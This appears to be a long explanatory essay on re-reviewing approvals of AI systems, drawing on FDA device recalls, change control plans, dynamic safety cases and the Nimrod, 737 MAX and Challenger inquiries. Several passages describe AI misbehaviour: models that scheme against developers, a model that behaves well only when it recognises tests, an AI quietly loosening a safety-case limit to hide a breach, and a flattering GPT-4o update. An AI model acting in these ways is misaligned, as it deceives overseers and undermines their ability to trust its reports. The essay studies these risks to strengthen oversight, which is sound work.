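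The best data come from medicine, where the law has required AI products to pass a review gate for decades. The FDA authorized its first two AI devices in 1995, both for cervical cancer screening, and has now authorized at least 1,357, according to a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Most do one narrow job, such as finding tumors in scans, so their history is only a rough guide to chatbots and AI agents.

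### Four causes and a case of each

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. By then TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Over roughly the next four years, the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, about nine times as many per year. At least 10 people were injured, according to the reports.

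The ninefold rise in reports after a major update is a good reason to review TruDi's approval again. It doesn't prove that the update made TruDi more dangerous, but a re-review doesn't require that proof. Nobody has confirmed the reports, and FDA warns that they can't establish what caused an accident. Surgeons may also have used TruDi more often, and publicity may have encouraged reporting. The current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury.

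New permissions can matter as much as a new model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of one set of security tasks with the access that vetted specialists get, but hardly any with ordinary access. A company that tested the model only with ordinary access would learn very little about what the model could do for the specialists.

New users and surroundings are harder to measure. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which 31 had reported problems with how people used them. Manufacturers recalled 12 of those 31 (39%), compared with 3.6% of the rest. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that usage problems roughly tripled the rate of recall, but the plausible range was from no effect to more than a tenfold increase. They suggest that such problems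 may arise when people use a device in settings unlike the original one. Weber and colleagues had a similar experience with software when they moved their exam-grading application from a laptop to a server and ran into four problems that their local tests had not predicted.

An approval can also go out of date when the system stays the same but the conditions in which it is used change. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans to help diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The current version detected 45% of cases among 300 patients, but only 12% among those whose lungs still worked fairly well. If doctors started scanning people earlier in the illness, Fibresolve would probably miss a larger share of cases.

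Fibresolve's positive results could also become less trustworthy in a group where the disease is less common. About 28% of the test patients had the disease, and 59% of Fibresolve's positive results were correct. If 10% had the disease, the same error rates would make 29% of positive results correct. That last figure is calculated, not observed, but researchers have measured the same kind of problem in a skin cancer model. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* reports that the model's probabilities became less reliable with a different group of patients, and that a simple local correction didn't dependably fix them.

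Finally, an approval may rest on weak evidence from the start. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning work secretly against its developers' intentions. The reviewers found no proper definition of the system, no classification of how serious a failure would be, and no estimate of the overall remaining risk. Without a definition of the system, a reader can't tell which later changes would undermine the argument.

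Medical approvals have a similar weakness. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device had little evidence behind it, the new one can have just as little, and so can later devices that are compared with it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that this has filled the market with tools whose benefit to patients few researchers have tested.

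### What recalls of medical devices show

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. A recall doesn't always remove a product from use, since the maker may correct it where it is.

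Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. This comparison measures how early recalls come, so it doesn't show that AI devices are twice as likely to fail. Only about 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7. This is probably because makers who skip clinical tests discover faults only after hospitals start using the device.

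Ren and colleagues' results make that explanation less certain. They found that makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. But makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. After adjusting for hardware and other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with hardware had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges overlapped heavily. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so the type of device may explain some of the association they found.

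A missing clinical study is still a warning sign, but having one isn't always much reassurance. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that 13 of 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only 4 of those 13 had details of the study design.

Recalls are a poor measure of how well a gate works, mainly because they depend on somebody noticing a fault. Overheating in a scanner is easier to notice than software overlooking one tumor in twenty, which may go undetected for years. Widely used devices also have more people who might find a fault. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast, but larger sales could explain part of the gap.

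A recall can be a good sign, because careful makers are more likely to look for faults. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that the maker did not label as recalls, so a company that quietly fixed a dangerous error would look better than one that announced it. The data don't cover safe devices that FDA refused or that makers never submitted. A recall after three years could mean either that FDA approved a bad device or that a good one had changed. A more useful study would compare each device's accuracy in hospitals with the accuracy its maker reported to get approval.

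### Approving changes in advance

A regulator could require a new application for every significant change to an approved device. This keeps the approval accurate, but patients have to wait for improvements, and the maker has a reason to leave small faults unfixed. If the regulator instead lets the maker update the device freely, the approval soon stops matching the device in use.

FDA now offers a compromise, the predetermined change control plan, under a law that Congress passed in 2022. The process works as follows, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025:

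1. The maker describes the changes it expects to make. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, all within the device's existing purpose. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether software will make the changes automatically.
2. For each change, the maker explains which data it will use, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will inform users and monitor the device.
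3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.
4. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it can't agree with the maker on the plan, it may still authorize the device without it.
5. The maker carries out a change, runs the promised tests and records the results. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without a new submission.

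In a webinar in January 2025, FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The maker's plan allows it to speed up the software as long as accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. The maker retrains the software, makes it 20% faster and finds accuracy statistically equivalent, so it needs no new submission. Later the maker wants to use the system with a different dose of the accompanying drug, which the plan doesn't cover, so it has to apply again. If it broke the plan and sold the device anyway, FDA could seize the product or seek a court order.

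Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, has used such a plan. The original version used only scans, and the new one also uses age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, a team that included IMVARIA staff, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. For the new version to pass, the results had to rule out a drop of more than 10 percentage points in either the share of cases it detected or the share of other patients it correctly cleared. The first share rose by 3.6 points and the second by 1.4, though both gains could be due to chance.

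Ten points is a generous margin for software that originally detected only 41% of cases. The margin would become dangerous if the maker compared each version only with the one before. Ten updates that each lost 2 points could all pass, though together they would lower the detection rate by 20 points. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep" and reports simulations in which it regularly occurs under approval rules that don't control the error rate. IMVARIA's test avoids it by comparing the new version with the one FDA originally authorized.

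Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates, a maker that tries 20 bad updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Stricter statistical rules can prevent this, but *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier rules of this kind assumed that the data do not change over time. Fibresolve's test patients come from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so the study can show that the new version does at least about as well as the old one on those patients, but not that either version works as well on patients today.

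The plan seems better than both alternatives for changes that a maker can foresee. The maker must choose the pass mark before seeing the result, and the plan saves reviewers' time. FDA needs that time, since one of its main AI units lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025, according to Tuoi Tre News. But FDA doesn't intend to re-review changes made properly under a plan, so a weak test in the plan could let through one bad update after another.

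Makers have been slow to adopt these plans. In 2024, 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorized had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. FDA published its final guidance only in December of that year, so the share may have risen since.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

A change control plan needs specific changes and a fixed purpose, but a general-purpose model has neither. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) summarizes FDA's account of the difficulty: generative AI accepts open-ended requests, performs several tasks, may answer similar questions differently, and can change when another company updates the underlying model. A hospital-software firm therefore can't describe in advance what its supplier's next model will do.

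FDA (2026) asked the public in August how it should regulate such devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA paper contains 26 questions, some about AI agents, and is not even draft guidance. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, device makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so nobody has tested these ideas on a real approval.

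Developers of general-purpose models could still use such plans for routine changes. For example, OpenAI might plan to compress a model to save memory and state beforehand how much the model's scores on dangerous tasks are allowed to rise. The plan would require a test even when nobody suspects an increase, which OpenAI's present rule for derived models does not.

The online shop could do the same for its refund assistant. The head of payments might agree in advance to raise the limit from 200 to 250 dollars if the assistant makes no more than 20 mistakes in 2,000 fresh requests and falls for no more than 30 of 200 tricks. A new model from the supplier would still have to go through the gate.

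### Safety cases that respond to measurements

A change control plan covers changes the maker makes. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Carlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to respond to other changes as well. The developer ties each claim in its safety case to a safety performance indicator, which it can keep measuring. If the measurement goes outside an agreed range, the developer has to reopen the part of the argument that depends on that claim.

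Suppose the shop claims that its assistant makes wrong payments on no more than 2% of refund requests. This supports its broader claim that automatic refunds cost less than staff time. Each week staff check 400 randomly chosen requests, and more than 8 wrong payments counts as a breach. After a breach, the software sends all refund requests to human staff and notifies the head of payments that both claims are in doubt. Automatic refunds resume only after someone has found the cause and the head of payments has signed again.

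If the true error rate is still 1%, this rule raises a false alarm about once a year. If a new model pushes the rate up to 3%, the rule has about an 85% chance of catching the change in the first week. With only 100 checks a week and the same 2% limit, it would raise about four false alarms a year and have only a 58% chance of catching the bad model in the first week. The indicator therefore needs a large enough sample as well as a sensible limit.

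*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) updates a numerical confidence in each claim, rather than only raising an alarm. Subjective logic separates a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. In its standard form, *r* good observations and *s* bad ones produce a belief of *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). Ten good weeks and no bad ones would give the shop a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17, while fifty good weeks would give 0.96 and 0.04. A claim with a short record would therefore get less confidence than one with a long record, even if neither had ever failed.

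Indicators for rare catastrophes are much harder to find. A developer that claims its model won't help anyone build a weapon can't wait for a few failures a year to test that claim. It can track how often expert testers get past the safeguards, but that depends on how good the testers are. A long period without incidents may mean only that nobody skilled has tried, or that the developer didn't detect the person who succeeded.

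The main policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't describe a full system of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends Google DeepMind's provision for updating safety cases after monitoring but asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. OpenAI's companion framework comes closer because it sets out conditions under which a justification may fail. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming argument want stated triggers for a new evaluation, a way to feed operating data back into the risk assessment, and explicit limits on which model versions and uses the argument covers.

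*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns of three practical obstacles: too much evidence, the difficulty of automatically revising an argument when the system's behavior changes, and a lack of common standards and tools.

A safety case that updates automatically may also go unread. If its dashboard shows green for fifty weeks, people will probably stop opening it, and the safety case becomes a passive control even though its data is current. The subjective-logic paper recognizes part of this problem, suggesting that regulators and auditors may prefer periodic summaries to a live stream. A summary helps only if someone has to act on it, which is why the shop's software stops paying refunds after a breach instead of just sending an email.

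Rewriting a safety case automatically is even riskier. If an AI system maintains the shop's safety case and the error rate reaches 3%, the system could make the argument consistent again by changing the claim from "no more than 2%" to "no more than 4%". Software can reasonably add new measurements automatically, but a person with the decision right should have to approve any change to a claim or a limit.

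### Dates, changes or constant measurement

The table compares three ways to decide when to look at an approval again.

| Method | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review on fixed dates | Staff time even if nothing has changed | Anything that happens between dates |
| Review after a change | A review for each reported change, and someone to watch for changes | Changes nobody reports, shifts in the outside world, weak original evidence |
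| Continuous measurement | Building the system, checking samples, investigating false alarms | Anything that has no indicator |

Continuous measurement takes staff time even when software does much of it, because someone still has to establish the right answers. If each of the shop's 400 weekly checks takes two minutes, staff spend about 700 hours a year on them. Quarterly reviews by four people for two days each would take about 256 hours a year. The weekly checks are worth the extra time if errors can grow quickly, as they can when strangers share tricks online. With one material change every two months, quarterly reviews alone would leave the record outdated about half the time.

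A technical lock on the settings is probably the best protection against changes the company makes itself. Changes among users and in the outside world need to be measured, because there may be no single event to report. In medicine, FDA's 2025 draft guidance discusses plans for detecting such changes after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

Weak original evidence is the easiest cause to overlook because it can make an approval unreliable even when nothing has changed. A scheduled review can catch it, but only if reviewers ask for new tests, since rereading the original file will probably lead them to the same conclusion.

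Lee and colleagues suggest a stronger version for medical devices, in which a clearance lapses unless the maker supplies confirming data. This puts the burden on the maker, whereas the yearly reviews of company frameworks under the EU Code and SB 53 leave existing releases in place. It would be difficult to decide how long a clearance should last. In Ren and colleagues' data, a quarter of the recalled devices were recalled within about nine months of approval, so a one-year clearance would have lapsed too late for them. A much shorter one might not give the maker time to collect enough data. A useful device could also lose its clearance because its maker filed late, though a regulator could reduce that harm by stopping new sales while letting hospitals keep the devices they already use.

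## What accident inquiries found about approvals that failed

Researchers who count recalls can tell that an approval went wrong, but they seldom learn what the approvers had read or who had objected. Accident investigators often do, because they get internal papers and question the staff. The House Transportation Committee's investigators spent 18 months on two crashes, received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews, according to its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). By comparison, the three outside researchers OpenAI let in after the Hugging Face attack had six days.

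### Nimrod: a safety case that its reviewers did not read

On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot duct. The manufacturers had created this danger in three steps, fitting the first hot duct in about 1969, another in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

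Rules introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The safety case for the Nimrod took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review for the government, quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser.

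Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary. Many people involved assumed that an aircraft flown for 30 years was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately did not disclose how much work it had left unfinished. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them.

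Three organisations backed the safety case, at least on paper. A rule against approving an aircraft with a catastrophic hazard still open might have helped only a little, because staff can close a hazard by relabelling it. The ministry's team later did this when it rated the fire risk "Tolerable".

The safety case was a passive control from the start, because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe and hardly anyone who flew or repaired the aircraft had seen it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew it existed. In November 2004, four months before work on the safety case ended, a hot duct burst on another Nimrod, and the review concluded that this should have been taken as a warning.

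The ministry was also trying to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years and had put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case, and a longer document would not have fixed either problem.

### Boeing 737 MAX: an assessment that fell behind the design

The engine placement on the 737 MAX tended to raise its nose, which can make an aircraft stall. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. Late in the design, it extended MCAS to more flight conditions and let it push the nose down much further. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that Boeing had not fully updated the certification documents to reflect these changes.

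The assessment was therefore outdated before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft in March 2017. Most re-review triggers, like the online shop's, take effect only after approval, so they would have missed this. A simple precaution is to have someone check on the day of the decision that the final design matches the version in the assessment.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 passengers and crew in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused the MCAS software to force the nose down when it shouldn't have, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The House committee also blamed faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. Such assumptions need rechecking whenever the software becomes more powerful, because pilots then have more to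 correct.

The FAA could not easily have done this for Boeing. *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for 'Horrific Culmination' of Failures* (Shepardson, 2020) reported that the House committee accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA and concealing the existence of MCAS from pilots. A duty to report material changes is weak if the company seeking approval also decides what is material. California's SB 53 has the same weakness.

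After the first crash, the MAX stayed in service, and its approval was not reopened in time to prevent a second crash less than five months later. The committee titled its section on the official risk analysis from those months "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. An audit like the one Anthropic commissions each year, which checks only whether the company followed its procedures, could therefore miss this kind of failure.

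The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members did not endorse it. The senior Republican, Sam Graves, complained that the inquiry "began by concluding that our system was broken and worked backwards from there", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Inquiries make much the same criticism of safety cases. Graves's complaint matters more for the committee's broad verdict, that the FAA had come to serve Boeing, than for the dates and documents in the report.

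### Challenger: engineers who had to prove the danger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Their data were patchy, and NASA managers challenged them. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. In testimony published by the MIT Energy Initiative as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes how an O-ring failed to contain the hot gas in a booster joint. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

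Engineers told the presidential commission under William Rogers that they felt they had to prove the Challenger launch was unsafe. Normally, the people who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe. This reversal matters most when the evidence is uncertain.

Suppose the invented company's reviewers sort its 1,000 systems into three groups. Of the 900 safe systems, 630 look safe, 225 are unclear and 45 look dangerous. Of the 100 unsafe ones, 5 look safe, 55 are unclear and 40 look dangerous. As before, a safe release earns $1 million and an unsafe one costs $20 million.

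| Rule | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems released | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release only what looks safe | 630 | 5 | 630 − 100 = +$530 million |
| Release everything that doesn't look dangerous | 855 | 60 | 855 − 1,200 = −$345 million |

The reviewers and their evidence are the same in both rows. The second rule is better if an unsafe release costs less than about $4 million (225 divided by 55), so it may suit a minor update to a shopping app, but it does not suit a space shuttle or a model that could help someone build a weapon.

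AI companies have differed over whether the burden of proof falls on those who think a model is safe or those who doubt it. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out a danger. OpenAI launched the overly flattering GPT-4o update because its testers' doubts were too vague to outweigh good test results.

The commission's account of the Challenger decision stressed that managers had repeatedly waived launch restrictions imposed because of the O-rings, and that the officials with the final say never learned of the engineers' objections. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had largely followed the rules, although many readers had concluded that they broke them under pressure. O-rings had shown damage on earlier flights that returned safely, and after each one NASA and Thiokol accepted a little more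 damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Haddon-Cave uses the same phrase for the fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s, which also stopped alarming people.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but they need different fixes. Stricter enforcement helps when people break the rules, but not when the standard slips a little with each approval. In that case, reviewers have to go back to the original standard. A company that judges each AI model mainly against the previous one, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-6.1, could let its standard slip in the same way.

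### Shorter cases with an owner

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the safety case but renaming it the "Risk Case", because its purpose is to manage risk rather than assume safety. Each aircraft type would have one concise risk case and one risk register. The regulator and the armed forces would write and maintain both instead of paying industry to, and the people who fly and repair the aircraft would have a major role. The risk case would need to give only reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British standard, the person responsible keeps reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

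The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, according to a speech by Haddon-Cave that the UK Judiciary published as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that the ministry later reviewed and rejected risk cases. The new name was probably the least important part of the proposal, because a team can assume its aircraft is safe under either name.

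Many of these complaints were already familiar. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that operators relied on consultants to write their safety cases and that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice. An earlier ONR guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors had an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings. Even so, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced shorter guidance in June, meant to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents. Seventeen years after the Nimrod review, the regulator was still trying to get companies to write safety cases for their own use.

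AI developers already write their own safety cases, so they have avoided the outsourcing that Haddon-Cave criticised. A more likely problem is that they lack a reviewer with no stake in the launch. A short case also helps, since a busy reviewer is more likely to finish it.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Leveson thinks the idea of a safety case is itself flawed, not just some examples of it. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses the term to mean an argument for why a system is safe. In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson objects that somebody can always produce such an argument, whether or not the system is safe. People who set out to prove safety will notice the evidence that supports it and interpret the rest to fit. Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify systems on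 the basis of an argument for safety.

The experiments on defending past decisions make this bias plausible, and so does the Nimrod accident. But Leveson overstates when writing that the Nimrod inquiry put primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave also blamed design flaws, budget cuts and specific managers he named, and he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

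Leveson wants engineers to start with what could go wrong. In one analysis by her method, engineers looked for ways a US missile defence system might launch by accident, and found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. Another of her examples is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which does not use safety cases. Before 1963 the navy lost a submarine every two or three years on average. Leveson testified that it had lost none in the 48 years after SUBSAFE began. In fact the Scorpion sank in 1968, but the navy had not certified that submarine under the programme. At the old rate the navy would have lost about 19 submarines, so luck is a poor explanation for the drop, although submarines also improved in other ways.

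Peter Wilkinson, who worked on the safety case rules for North Sea oil platforms, answered Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts the point about confirmation bias and says this is why British and Australian regulators rigorously challenge each offshore safety case. He considers the submarine fleet a poor comparison because one organisation runs a few similar classes, whereas oil platforms differ widely. He also quotes a 2003 review of the British system, which found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify hazards. For some companies, preparing a safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. Wilkinson helped to build such systems in two countries, so he has a stake in the debate, as Leveson does because of her own method.

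The two camps also disagree about whether fixed procedures avoid the bias. Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, argued in an email discussion that every kind of regulation is subject to it, because developers always choose which facts to show. Leveson (2014), in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, replied that nobody is free to select evidence under a required process, and that the US government would struggle to find and pay enough regulators able to judge open-ended arguments. Chambers seems right about the bias, since BAE could follow the required steps and still leave hazards open. But a fixed list of tests at least makes a missing test obvious.

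Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, support the method but call confirmation bias a credible concern. They reject some other objections, such as the claim that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. They also admit that the evidence that safety cases work is poor. Much of it comes from interviews and accounts of single projects, and the same is true of the evidence for most alternatives. They would rather ask when a safety case works better than spending the same money on something else.

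*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) tries to repair the method. It asks people writing a safety case to search for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail, and record each one with its answer. They can also write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. Squair (2014), an engineer in the same email thread as Leveson, wanted something similar and also asked for "pitiless" reviews by people with no interest in the result.

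Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether each piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they discuss compares the probability of the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

A result near 1 means strong support, and 0 means none. The belief that the Nimrod was safe rested on its long flying record, but by 2004 it had carried its permanent refuelling equipment for only about 15 years. Suppose, for illustration, that the flaw would cause one fatal fire in the fleet every 30 years on average. The chance of 15 years without a fire would then be about 61% with the flaw and 100% without it. The measure comes to 0.39 / 1.61, or about 0.24, so the long record was weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgments such as "low" or "high"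 to numbers, but the question is useful either way.

The measure is especially useful for AI. If a model can recognise tests and behave well only during them, it will pass whether or not it is safe, so the measure is close to zero. This is partly why Apollo Research put little weight on GPT-6 Astra's good results.

Leveson and her critics disagree less than it seems, since both want someone to look hard for ways the system could fail. Their remaining disagreement matters more for AI than for oil platforms, because Wilkinson's defence of safety cases depends on a strong regulator that challenges them, and most AI releases have no regulator that can refuse them. Until they do, Leveson's objection applies almost fully to AI safety cases, and developers should pay someone to write the opposing case.

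### How far the lessons apply to AI

Boeing wanted to get its aircraft to market quickly, and the British ministry wanted to save money. AI companies seem to face similar pressures from launch dates and competitors. In all three accidents, information that should have stopped the approval existed somewhere in the organisation beforehand. OpenAI's early warnings before the Hugging Face attack fit the same pattern.

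Theory is a much weaker guide to how an AI system will behave than to how an aircraft will. Any engineer who had looked closely at the Nimrod could have predicted the danger, because fuel on a hot pipe burns. Nobody can predict what a language model will do by inspecting its design in that way. Careful reading of the Nimrod file would have revealed an open hazard. It might not be enough with an AI company's file, which could list every hazard as closed and omit the most important one.

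Feakins and colleagues think AI developers could nonetheless borrow more from older industries than they do. They object that developers start most AI safety cases after a model exists and base the claim that it is safe on tests that found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers test aircraft but also rely on decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to cover a model from the choice of training data to its retirement. They warn that a case written only for the launch could become "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's term for documents that reassure people without protecting them. But they expect many of the older industries' quantitative methods to transfer badly to AI.

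AI developers can't justify their designs as fully as aerospace engineers are expected to, because they often don't know which training decisions make a model safe. They can still record those decisions and the assumptions behind them. If OpenAI's staff had written down why they trusted users' ratings when they trained GPT-4o, a reviewer could have asked whether users also give high ratings to flattery.

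AI models also change much faster than aircraft. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of a design from 1967, while OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 about a month after GPT-6. At that pace, a safety case that takes four years would be useless. So would an inquiry that takes 18 months, unless its lessons are about the company's habits rather than one model. Standards can also slip faster when approvals are more frequent.

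AI systems are often easier to withdraw than aircraft. OpenAI removed the GPT-4o update within days, while the Boeing 737 MAX kept flying until a second crash. A company can reasonably accept weaker proof of safety for a product that it can switch off before serious harm occurs, but not for a model whose weights are public or that could do damage during testing.

All three inquiries are limited by having begun with a disaster. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general were too long, poorly understood and seldom used, yet most of the aircraft they covered did not crash. A bad safety case is therefore a reason to worry but a poor predictor of an accident. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the duct hazard stand out in the Nimrod file now. In 2004 it was one of many hazards that BAE had left open.

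An AI company could correct for this by investigating some of its successful approvals as thoroughly as its failures. Each year it might pick ten at random and let outsiders read the internal messages and interview the reviewers. If the outsiders found unread reports and overruled objections in most of these approvals too, the company would know that its good record was partly due to luck.
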